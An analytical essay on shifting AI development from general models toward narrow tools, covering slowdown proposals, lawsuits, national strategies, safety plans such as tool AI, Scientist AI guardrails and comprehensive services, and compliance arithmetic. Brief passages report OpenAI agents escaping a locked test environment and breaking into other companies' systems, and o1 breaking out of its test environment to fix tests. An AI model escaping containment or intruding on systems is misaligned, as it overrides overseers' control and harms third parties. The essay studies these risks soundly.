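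On 3 November 2026, US voters sided against data centres in nearly all of 41 local measures in 10 states, as Political Wire reported in *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (November 2026). The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota. These votes have consequences that poll answers do not, but they are poor evidence of what people think about general AI. Opponents talked about electricity bills, water and air pollution, and a data centre that ran only narrow tools, such as protein models, would also use power and water.

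Town votes against data centers could affect the choice between general models and narrow tools. If enough towns refuse, computing power will become scarcer and more expensive. That would hurt developers of general models most, because they currently need the most computing power. But one town's vote doesn't bind another, so developers can build elsewhere.

### Researchers' doubts about the present approach

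In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, published a survey of 475 people, mostly academics. Of the respondents, 76% thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can do the full range of human mental work. Even so, 70% opposed halting AGI research until people could fully control such systems.

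People who doubt the current method don't necessarily expect narrow tools to replace it. LeCun, for example, thinks today's language models will fall short, but he wants to replace them with systems that could learn almost any task. The respondents answered before general models reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 Mathematical Olympiad and before METR found that Anthropic's progress had sped up, so some would probably answer differently now.

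### What developers say they are building

Google DeepMind already makes narrow tools, but its leaders expect AGI soon. Hassabis expects it within two to three years, according to The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (October 2026). Shane Legg, another co-founder, put the chance of a "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at over 50%, with a provisional estimate of 65%, as Digg reported in November 2026. These predictions don't commit the company to building AGI, but a company that thinks a rival could have AGI within three years has an obvious reason to keep working on it.

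Microsoft has come closest to endorsing specialisation. In November 2025 Mustafa Suleyman, who leads its AI division, proposed a "humanist superintelligence" that would work on particular problems within set limits, with medical diagnosis as a leading example. In *Building Medical Superintelligence* (October 2026), Microsoft reported that its diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, correctly diagnosed 83% of very hard simulated cases, compared with 36% for physicians with reference materials.

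But MAI-DxO, which Microsoft introduced in 2025, coordinated general language models that played the parts of several doctors. That makes it a specialised product in the same sense as Harvey's original legal assistant. Microsoft was also training its own general models. Its plan could lead to excellent medical tools without anyone stopping work on general models.

### Slowing down general models

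During 2026, several developers became more willing to slow down. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped a locked test environment and broke into at least two other companies' systems. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, later said, "We may have to pace the rate of AI development", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

On 28 July, AI company employees published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. It had 1,134 signatories that day, including Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). They wanted the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development in case that became necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*), but they did not ask for a slowdown yet.

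OpenAI went further that autumn, announcing that it had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). Florida had already asked a judge to stop the company from developing new models without outside oversight. The pause shows that a leading developer can stop its largest training for a time, but OpenAI planned to resume the same kind of work rather than build something narrower.

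In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) also wants to slow AI development while keeping the same goal. He proposes laws that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside companies. Developers would also have to wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait and delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, according to *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* (Parekh, 2026).

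Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable". He fears authoritarian states would build powerful AI first, and he believes developers can make the technology safe. A former biologist, he joined the field because he thought AI would become the best way to speed up medical research. People who favour narrow tools often promise cures too, so the disagreement is partly about which kind of AI would find them.

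A slower pace would help narrow tools a little, though that is not its purpose. Suppose a developer produces a new general model every six months, and a 90-day wait stops all work on the next one. Each generation would then take nine months, so a narrow tool that would have stayed ahead for two generations would do so for 18 months instead of a year. The real gain would be smaller because much of the work could continue during the wait.

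### Demands from outside the industry

In October 2025, signatories of a statement on superintelligence called for a ban on developing it until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. The Future of Life Institute, which organised the statement, said the signatories were calling for "controllable AI tools that solve specific problems" in areas such as health and energy, not for slower AI development. This is the clearest demand for a shift towards narrow tools, but the ban would still let developers improve general models up to the level of superintelligence.

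A broader coalition drafted *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (Future of Life Institute, 2026) in New Orleans that January. Its preamble condemns a "race to replace" people in their jobs, relationships and decisions. The endorsers come from across the political spectrum and include the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, Donald Trump's former chief strategist Steve Bannon, and Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice. But most of the principles they endorsed concern human control, children and legal responsibility, and a general model with an off switch could satisfy many of them.

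On 12 November 2026, four nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in a San Francisco court to block further development of the most advanced models. They sued under California's laws against unfair business practices and cited company leaders' own warnings. Three of the four had also endorsed the declaration, so support for the two demands overlaps.

The nonprofits list the development of AGI or superintelligence among five practices they call unlawful, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026). This claim challenges the development of general AI more directly than the other cases do. Swenson (2026), in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, describes the request more broadly, as an order against developing or deploying new AI models. An order that broad might cover new narrow tools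 like AlphaFold as well as new chatbots. No court had ruled when the nonprofits filed, and an order could only forbid some systems, not make the companies spend the money they saved on other systems.

| Demand | General models that developers could still build |
|---|---|
| Amodei's proposed laws | Those that pass the required checks, after any waiting period |
| Statement on superintelligence | Those below superintelligence |
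| Florida's request about OpenAI | New ones with outside oversight |
| Eight other states' suits against OpenAI | Those that do not improve themselves, or that OpenAI can ensure share human values |
| The nonprofits' lawsuit | Possibly none at the frontier |

### National strategies

The US government favours rapid AI development. In late September 2026, Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on "Super Intelligence" that covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Trump wants to stay ahead of China and has encouraged the companies to police themselves. Swenson notes, however, that Trump is open to more guardrails and that the Democrats who won control of Congress in November want regulation.

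China puts more emphasis on using AI throughout the economy. Its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 aims for more than 70% use of AI agents and smart devices by 2027, and it covers science, industry, consumer goods and public services. The plan also calls for better foundation models, and many of the applications would run on them, so it doesn't seem to be a policy only for narrow tools. In September 2025 the head of Alibaba said his company was aiming for artificial superintelligence.

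The European Union took a similarly mixed approach in its Apply AI strategy of October 2025. The European Commission planned to put about €1 billion toward AI in fields such as health care, energy and manufacturing, while also supporting frontier AI. All three governments would welcome more specialised products, but none has asked its leading developers to stop making general models. Before agreeing to a joint shift, American officials who fear losing a race would also want proof that Chinese companies had stopped making general models.

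### How much time there may be

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, predicted in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 10 November 2026) that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down substantially. The group also gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI would outdo top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

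The forecasters' largest piece of evidence was METR's estimate that Anthropic's pace of progress had about doubled, with AI responsible for roughly 80% of the increase. This implies that the pace would have risen by about 20% without AI, and that AI sped up the work by a factor of about 1.7 (2/1.2). Less than three months earlier, even with their most aggressive model, the forecasters had put the chance of that much acceleration by November at less than 4%.

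The estimate is sensitive to METR's figure. With METR's lower estimate of a 1.4-fold overall speedup, the same arithmetic gives AI a factor of only 1.3. Lifland and colleagues also tried several simpler methods, most of which put the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher between mid-2027 and mid-2028. Some of these methods use the same evidence from Anthropic, so their agreement is weaker support for those dates than it would be if the methods were independent.

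These forecasts have moved a lot. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) had already moved one forecaster's date for AI that could replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028 after three months. The group has also overestimated the pace of progress. Its 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*, described rapid progress toward superintelligence, but Lifland and Kokotajlo's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, which they later revised to about 75%.

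An error of that size would turn a 12-month wait into 16 to 18 months. A company's new AI infrastructure takes about four years to lose half its value, and industrial countries needed eight years to phase out CFCs after signing a treaty. The new Congress doesn't meet until January 2027. If the forecasters are even roughly right, shifting to narrow tools only once old equipment wears out would be too late to affect the systems they are worried about. Their prediction assumes that nobody slows down, though, so it is no evidence that governments and developers couldn't gain more time.

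## Safety strategies that depend on narrow systems

Several plans for avoiding an AI disaster depend on systems that are less than fully general agents. The plans restrict different properties, though people often call all of these systems "tool AI". Some plans limit what a system may do but not how broad its abilities are, so a developer could follow them without giving up general models.

### Systems that advise but do not act

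Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised a nonprofit that wanted to give a superhuman AI goals in harmony with human ones in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (Karnofsky, 2012). He thought such a project would have more than a 90% chance of ending in disaster even if 100 of the best experts had checked the design. He preferred to start from software like Google Maps, which scores many routes by distance and traffic, shows the best one and lets the driver reject it.

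In Karnofsky's account, a tool and an agent both start by calculating which action would best achieve some aim, given a fixed set of data. A tool then displays the action and the reasons for it, while an agent carries it out. Programmers can usually separate these two steps, so he expected that they could build a "tool-AGI" with general intelligence that only made suggestions. If such a tool needed more data, it could display what to collect and why. He thought security measures were the right way to stop anyone who wanted to release an agent to gain power over rivals.

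This plan does not require any of the three forms of shift to narrow tools, because a tool-AGI is a general model. It does require developers to stop releasing powerful agents, which several leading companies now sell. The separation Karnofsky relied on is also easy to undo, because anyone with programmatic access to a tool's suggestions can write a short program that carries them out.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more detailed plan for AI without agency, called Scientist AI. The system would combine a world model, which produces theories that could explain the available data, with an inference machine, which uses those theories to answer questions with probabilities. The researchers want to train the system so that it has no reason to influence events. For example, an election forecast can change how people vote, so the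 system could estimate the result in a world where the system did not exist.

Scientist AI would have broad knowledge but no agency. It may need to understand medicine, politics and deception to predict whether an action will hurt people. Bengio and colleagues mention narrowing a system's knowledge to one field as a separate way to reduce risk, alongside limiting its actions and how far ahead it can plan. Building Scientist AI would therefore test whether people can get what they want from non-agentic AI, but would reveal little about whether narrow systems would be enough.

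"Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks: Can Scientist AI Offer a Safer Path?" proposes using Scientist AI to help scientists, to help researchers build smarter AI more safely, and to act as a guardrail for agents that other people build. The guardrail would estimate the chance that a proposed action causes harm and block the action if that chance exceeded a set limit. Choosing the limit is hard because small risks add up. If the limit is one in a million, an agent that takes a million independent actions, each with a risk just below the limit, has about a 63% chance of causing harm at least once.

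The paper is a research plan. It gives reasons to expect that Scientist AI would become safer with more computing power, mainly because its training has a single best solution, but it does not test a finished system.

### General ability from many services

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019), a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Eric Drexler questioned whether highly capable AI had to be a single agent. He proposed thinking of AI as a growing collection of services, such as translation and engineering design. As developers automated more of their own research, the collection would come to include services that develop new services. It could eventually do almost any task at a superhuman level. Some of the services would be agents, but no agent would need to run the whole collection or improve itself.

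Drexler called this comprehensive AI services. In a talk published by Effective Altruism (2018), he explained that "comprehensive" serves the same purpose as "general" in AGI but doesn't suggest a single agent.

A service in this sense need not be a narrow tool. Drexler points out that a translation system can draw on very broad knowledge of the world even if its only task is translation. One general model can supply many services, so Drexler's picture is compatible with specialised products built on a general model. It is also compatible with general and narrow models coexisting, if developers train some services separately. It does not require anyone to stop improving general models.

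Drexler offered the model both as a description of how AI was developing and as a safer way to develop it. He argued that all-purpose agents would offer no compelling value once services could do the same work. But he also warned that services could empower people with bad intentions and make dangerous agents easier to build. Low demand for all-purpose agents would reduce this risk but not remove it, because if everyone could buy excellent help with AI development, one careless group could still build such an agent.

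### Barring a combination of properties

Aguirre's plan would restrict generality only in combination with autonomy and capability. It would let developers build systems strong in one of the three properties, require much more careful management of systems strong in two, and prohibit systems that combine all three at or above the level of top human experts. Chapter 9 of *Keep The Future Human* gives passive general systems that answer questions as an example of what the plan could still allow.

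If a permitted system acted on its own, its developer would have to guarantee limits on its actions. Aguirre uses "guarantee" to mean a stated probability of failure and a reason to believe it, as engineers provide in other safety-critical fields. He hopes that mathematical proofs could eventually supply some of these guarantees, for instance by showing that a person can always switch a system off. Programmers can already prove simple properties of short programs, but proving them for a large neural network is far harder.

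To enforce the restriction, Aguirre wants governments to measure and cap the computation used to train and run AI models. Developers of systems with all three properties would face strict liability, meaning they would pay for harm even if they had been careful. Developers of weaker or more controllable systems could qualify for protection from this liability. Regulators would require more evidence of safety for riskier systems. Only a handful of companies make specialised AI chips, so he expects governments to be able to enforce much of this through them.

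His essay series *A Better Path for AI* (May 2026) develops the plan. Future of Life Institute's *Why We Should Build AI Tools, Not AI Replacements*, a podcast episode about the series, describes a case for purpose-built tools, with limits on access and guardrails outside the AI. The launch notice, which the blog Donline (2026) reposted, promises rules that would make controllable tools more profitable than autonomous agents. It also promises limits on computation that would block superintelligence but leave "beneficial AI development wide open".

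The plan needs a worldwide ceiling on general models, not their complete replacement. How much progress it would reverse depends on when governments impose the ceiling. In early 2025 Aguirre judged that permitted tools would probably be manageable as long as they stayed comparable to the most advanced systems of the time. If governments had adopted this standard then, they would have asked developers to stop making general models more capable. By late 2026 general models were much more capable, so the same standard would require companies to withdraw products that customers use every day.

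### Why tools might become agents

Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, argues that people will not keep AI in an advisory role for long. The first half of the argument is economic. Customers want results more than advice, just as a driver who asks for directions wants to reach the destination. Requiring a person to approve every action also slows the work down, and this matters more as the AI gets faster. If a job takes an AI 90 minutes and a human reviewer 10 minutes, review takes up 10% of the total time, and that share grows as the AI speeds up.

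| Time the AI takes | Total with review | Total without review | Speedup from removing the reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 minutes | 100 minutes | 90 minutes | 1.1 times |
| 9 minutes | 19 minutes | 9 minutes | 2.1 times |
| 0.9 minutes | 10.9 minutes | 0.9 minutes | 12 times |

The reviewer may also become less useful. In chess contests that allowed computer help, people at first chose most of the moves and used programs to catch blunders. Later they mostly chose among moves that the programs suggested. By about 2007, according to Gwern, human mistakes increasingly decided games, including clicking on the wrong square.

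The second half of the argument is that agents learn better than tools because they can choose which examples to study, how long to work on a problem and which experiment to try next. AlphaGo first learned to predict the moves in a collection of human games. It became superhuman only after it played against itself, which let it explore positions that had not come up in human games. A tool that learns from a fixed collection of human examples has little data on situations that people avoid.

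Gwern adds a short proof that the best agent is at least as good as the best tool, provided that the agent has enough data to learn when acting does not help. An agent can do everything a tool can, because it can give an answer and take no other action. The proof compares performance on a task and leaves out the risk of accidents. A buyer who cannot be sure that an agent will refrain from acting may reasonably pay more for a system that cannot act.

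A related post, *Tools want to become agents*, describes how a tool could recommend its own release. If someone asks it for the best plan to achieve a goal with the available resources, those resources include the AI itself, so the best plan may be to let it act. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from If Anyone Builds It, goes further, arguing that training AI to be more effective tends to make it behave more like an agent, even if its developers want a docile tool. One of its examples is OpenAI's o1, which broke out of its test environment to fix some broken tests.

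Gwern's argument is a serious problem for Karnofsky's plan, and for Scientist AI if it is meant to replace agents entirely. It is a weaker objection to narrow tools, since AlphaGo learned by acting but could only play Go. If Gwern is right, a developer that made only narrow systems would face pressure to make them autonomous. The pressure to make them general has other sources, mainly helpful transfer between tasks and the money a company can earn selling one model to many industries.

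### Liability and the demand for reliability

Gwern accepts that laws and fear of rare disasters could slow the adoption of agents, but expects the pressure to continue. Whether the law can counter it depends partly on who pays when something goes wrong. A company that cares only about money will remove a human reviewer when

cost of review > share of the harm it pays × harm that review prevents.

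Suppose a review costs $20 and lowers the chance of a $50,000 mistake from one in 1,000 to one in 5,000. It prevents $40 of harm on average. A company that pays for all the harm will keep the reviewer. One that pays for a quarter of it saves only $10 per review, which is less than the review costs, so it will let the AI act alone.

The think tank interface proposes moving more liability to developers as agents become more autonomous. It takes the idea from Britain's Automated Vehicles Act, which shifts liability from the person in the car to the manufacturer or software developer once the car reaches a certain level of autonomy. Developers would then have a reason to add features such as approval steps and live monitoring. An article in Lawfare argues that users who understand the risks should carry part of the burden. For example, it argues that OpenAI should not automatically be responsible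 if a doctor treats a patient solely on the basis of GPT-5's analysis. Otherwise developers might hold back imperfect tools that do more good than harm.

These proposals assign responsibility to whoever has control, but the law has been slow to develop. AIhub reports that the European Union has withdrawn its AI Liability Directive and that a further proposal delays meaningful enforcement of its AI Act to 2027–2028.

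Stronger liability would also have limits. If an AI makes fewer mistakes without a reviewer than with one, as in the later chess contests, liability gives its owner another reason to remove the reviewer. A company also can't pay more than it owns, so a developer worth $1 trillion that caused $5 trillion of damage would pay for at most a fifth of it, and nobody could collect after the worst disasters. Liability can therefore do more to prevent ordinary accidents than to prevent the catastrophes that concern Aguirre and Bengio.

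Customers' preferences could also help. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) treats autonomy as a design choice and defines five levels by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. A certificate could record the level, so a hospital could insist on a system whose users approve each important step. In *Steering AI Beyond Automation*, Unger and Narayanan (2026) reject the idea that AI inherently tends toward full automation. They blame both economic incentives and the culture of computer science for the present emphasis on automation, and want more research on systems that help people work together.

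Reliability matters most to buyers who would suffer from a mistake themselves. A bank has good reason to keep a person in charge of large payments, but programmers already give agents a lot of freedom because they can test the code and discard it if it fails. Demand for reliability can keep advisory tools in business for a long time, but that isn't enough for a safety plan that fails if anyone builds a dangerous agent.

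### Four tests of narrowness

Any plan that treats narrow systems more leniently needs a way to recognise them. An inspector could look at four things, but any of them can be misleading.

| Test | What the inspector checks | A general system that could pass | A narrow system that could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Number of operations used in training | A small model that learned from a large one | A very large protein or driving model |
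| Training data | Whether the data come from one field | A programming model that picked up knowledge of many subjects | A legal tool that needed general text to learn language |
| Tested abilities | Scores outside the permitted field | A model whose developer suppressed its other abilities | A medical tool that happens to do well in biology |
| Permitted use | What the product or licence allows | Any general model with a restrictive licence | A tool whose maker describes its purpose too broadly |

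Computation is the easiest of these to measure, because large training runs need many chips. But a developer could train a general model abroad or before the rule took effect, then distil it into a small one. If the original took 10^26 operations and the copy took 10^23, an inspector who counted only the copy's operations would miss 99.9% of the total. In an appendix to his essay on Keep The Future Human, Aguirre therefore counts computation recursively, so that a model's total includes the computation behind any AI output used to train it, back to the point where a person significantly changed that output. This closes the loophole in principle, but AI now produces so much text and code that an inspector would struggle to trace where all of it came from.

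A data test would work best for tools that do not use language. Weather records contain no legal advice, so an inspector could be fairly confident that a system trained only on them is narrow. An inspector checking text or code would have to read enormous collections and guess what a model might learn from each part.

Testing a model's abilities is more direct. Aguirre defines a narrow system as one that needs retraining for each new task, so inspectors could try to teach the model another subject and measure how much training it needs. This would be a stronger test than asking questions, and it could expose abilities that a developer had hidden but not removed. However, the amount of training needed depends heavily on what the inspectors try to teach. They would also need access to the model's weights, which companies guard closely.

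Permitted use is the simplest test of whether a system is narrow to write into a contract, but it is the weakest for safety. A general model licensed only for dental work can still write code, and the licence would not bind a thief who copied its weights.

### The EU definition and a draft treaty

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, combines some of these tests. It defines a general-purpose AI model as one that displays significant generality and can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks", regardless of how the company sells it.

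The EU AI Act does not specify how many tasks a model must be able to perform to count as general-purpose. In July 2025 the European Commission published guidelines with a rough rule that a model is probably general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. The guidelines allow exceptions in both directions. For example, a model that only transcribes speech would not count as general-purpose even if its training took 10^24 operations.

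Under this rule, most weather and protein systems would be narrow, which matches ordinary usage. A large language model trained from scratch on legal text would be a harder case. It would meet the rough rule because it generates language, and its developer would have to show that it could do little else. Lawyers are still working out the details, and LawAI has announced the first scholarly commentary solely on the Act's provisions for general-purpose models.

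The Act mainly imposes duties on developers of these models, such as documenting how the models work. Misclassifying a model usually results in unnecessary or missing paperwork. If the same definition determined whether a company could build a model at all, companies would have far more reason to design models that fall outside it and to fight it in court.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit, proposed a stricter system in November 2025. Its draft treaty would prohibit training runs above 10^24 operations and require monitoring of those between 10^22 and 10^24. The treaty's governing body could vote to exempt fields it judged safe, such as self-driving cars and medical technology.

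This limit is at most a tenth of what Aguirre estimated for leading models in early 2025, so frontier developers would have to stop training models at their current scale. Many narrow tools would fall under the limit without an exemption. For example, training GraphCast took at most about 2 × 10^22 operations, assuming its chips never sat idle.

The exemptions are riskier for the next generation of narrow tools. A driving system that learns from billions of hours of video and follows spoken instructions could acquire much broader abilities. A vote to exempt self-driving cars would then exempt the model with the most potential to become general. The governing body could reduce this risk by testing each exempt model's abilities as well as checking its intended use.

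### Ten developers and one restriction

A good definition still leaves the problem of compliance. Suppose ten developers agree not to train a certain kind of general model, and each keeps the agreement for a year with an independent probability of 0.95. The chance that all ten do so is

0.95^10 ≈ 0.60.

There is a 40% chance that at least one developer breaks the agreement, even though each looks reliable individually. If the same odds apply every year, the chance that nobody breaks it in five years is about 8%.

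Monitoring can reduce the number of violations that succeed. If inspectors stop four out of five attempts in time, the chance that a given developer completes a forbidden model falls from 5% to 1%. The chance that none of the ten developers completes one rises to 0.99^10, or about 90%. Inspections might also discourage some developers from trying, which would raise that chance further.

A shared limit on chips works differently. Suppose no developer may own more than half the chips that a forbidden training run needs. One violator then cannot complete the run alone, and the restriction fails only if at least two break it and pool their chips. The chance that at most one does so is

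0.95^10 + 10 × 0.05 × 0.95^9 ≈ 0.91.

| Arrangement | No forbidden model after one year | No forbidden model after five years |
|---|---|---|
| Promises only | 60% | 8% |
| Monitoring that stops four in five attempts | 90% | 60% |
| Chip limit that forces two violators to cooperate | 91% | 64% |
| Monitoring and chip limit | 99.6% | 98% |

(The last row assumes that inspectors detect each violator separately, although two companies that pooled their chips might be easier to catch.)

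The combination does so much better because it fails only if two developers break the agreement and both escape detection, so neither safeguard has to be nearly perfect. But the calculation assumes the chip limit stays effective. If better methods halve the computing power that a forbidden model needs, one developer can train it alone within the limit, and the limit adds nothing until governments tighten it. Cheaper training would also bring in new developers. With 20 developers instead of ten, the first figure in the table falls from 60% to 36%.

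Developers' decisions are not really independent either. If each stayed in only because the others did, one violation could lead to nine more. At the opposite extreme, the only risk might be a single crisis, such as a war, with a 5% chance of making all ten break the agreement at once. All ten would then comply 95% of the time, which is better than 60%, but the chip limit would do little to stop a violation by all ten.

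These probabilities are illustrative, since nobody knows how likely a real developer is to comply, but they show where effort would help most. With promises alone, raising each developer's reliability from 95% to 97% improves the one-year figure only from 60% to 74%, less than either monitoring or the chip limit achieves.

### Dangerous tools and combined tools

Even with perfect compliance, narrow tools would still pose risks. Aguirre compares a tool with a chainsaw and an uncontrolled AI with a pet tiger. A chainsaw can kill someone, but it has no tendency to attack its owner. The chapter on tools lists dangers that would remain, including help with chemical weapons, mass impersonation, personalised manipulation and widespread loss of jobs.

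A rule that exempted every narrow medical tool could exempt some that are easy to misuse. In 2022 Fabio Urbina and colleagues at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals described an experiment with their own drug-design software, which normally penalised toxic molecules. They changed it to reward toxicity, and in less than six hours it produced about 40,000 molecules that met their threshold, including the nerve agent VX and others that the software predicted to be more toxic. The researchers did not make any of them, and making a chemical weapon is much harder than drawing its structure.

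Confining a tool to one field limits the kinds of harm it can do, which makes the harm easier to anticipate. For example, regulators know to ask about poisons when they inspect software that designs molecules. They would therefore do better to base exemptions for narrow tools on each tool's field and level of danger than to assume that every narrow tool is safe.

Someone could also connect many narrow tools to make a general system, as Belova and colleagues would do with their small expert models. Drexler's services would be general in this way. Aguirre recommends such combinations as long as people can monitor how the parts work together and no single part comes close to AGI.

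The danger of combining narrow tools depends largely on what coordinates them. If a person chooses each tool and checks each result, the system is general but not autonomous. If software chooses the tools, much of the system's generality may be in that software. Regulators who examined only individual models could approve every specialized model and still miss a capable coordinator. They would catch it by examining whole systems, but customers often build these systems from parts they bought separately, so regulators would have to monitor thousands of companies instead of ten developers.

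### How much reversal each strategy needs

The strategies can be ranked by how far leading developers would have to retreat from general models, starting with the least.

| Strategy | Change it needs | If one leading developer refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow tools for defence, such as biosecurity or verification | Coexistence | The tools still work, but may face stronger threats |
| Scientist AI as a guardrail | Developers add it to their agents | That developer's agents have no guardrail |
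| Comprehensive AI services | Specialised products or coexistence | The services continue, but somebody may build a dangerous agent |
| Karnofsky's tool AI, or Scientist AI instead of agents | Developers keep general models but stop making powerful agents | The plan can fail |
| Aguirre's barred combination | A worldwide ceiling on general models | The plan can fail |
| Narrow tools only | Worldwide replacement | The plan fails by definition |

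A defensive tool can do some good without an agreement among AI developers. For example, a company that makes DNA to order could use a narrow model to recognise dangerous sequences that customers had disguised. This would block some attacks even while general models kept improving. An attacker could look for a supplier that did not screen its orders, so the benefit would grow as more suppliers screened theirs. But these suppliers are a different group from AI developers, and they would not have to give up a profitable product.

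Verification tools could also make the more demanding plans easier to carry out. A narrow system might learn to tell from a data centre's power use whether its chips were training a large model. In the example with ten developers, if such tools raised the share of attempts that inspectors stop from 80% to 95%, the chance of a year without a forbidden model would rise from 90% to about 98%, even without a chip limit. Governments could pay to develop these tools now and decide later whether to use them to enforce a restriction.

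The table would be in a different order if it ranked the plans by how much protection each might give. A guardrail on most agents leaves the rest unchecked, and better DNA screening does not stop an AI that attacks computer networks. The plans at the bottom of the table aim to prevent the most dangerous systems from existing, so a single refusal can undo them.

A restriction might not have to be permanent. The Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that studies emerging technologies, interviewed experts for a scenario in which people develop powerful tools with limited agency. Nearly all of them preferred that future, at least for the near term. A project member later explained that they mostly saw it as an interim path, which would give society time to prepare and leave open the option of building AGI.

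A shorter restriction also has fewer chances to fail. If monitoring stops four in five attempts, the chance of getting through two years without a forbidden model is 82% in the example, compared with 60% for five years. But developers that expected to resume soon would keep their chips, staff and unfinished models ready, which they would also need to break the agreement.
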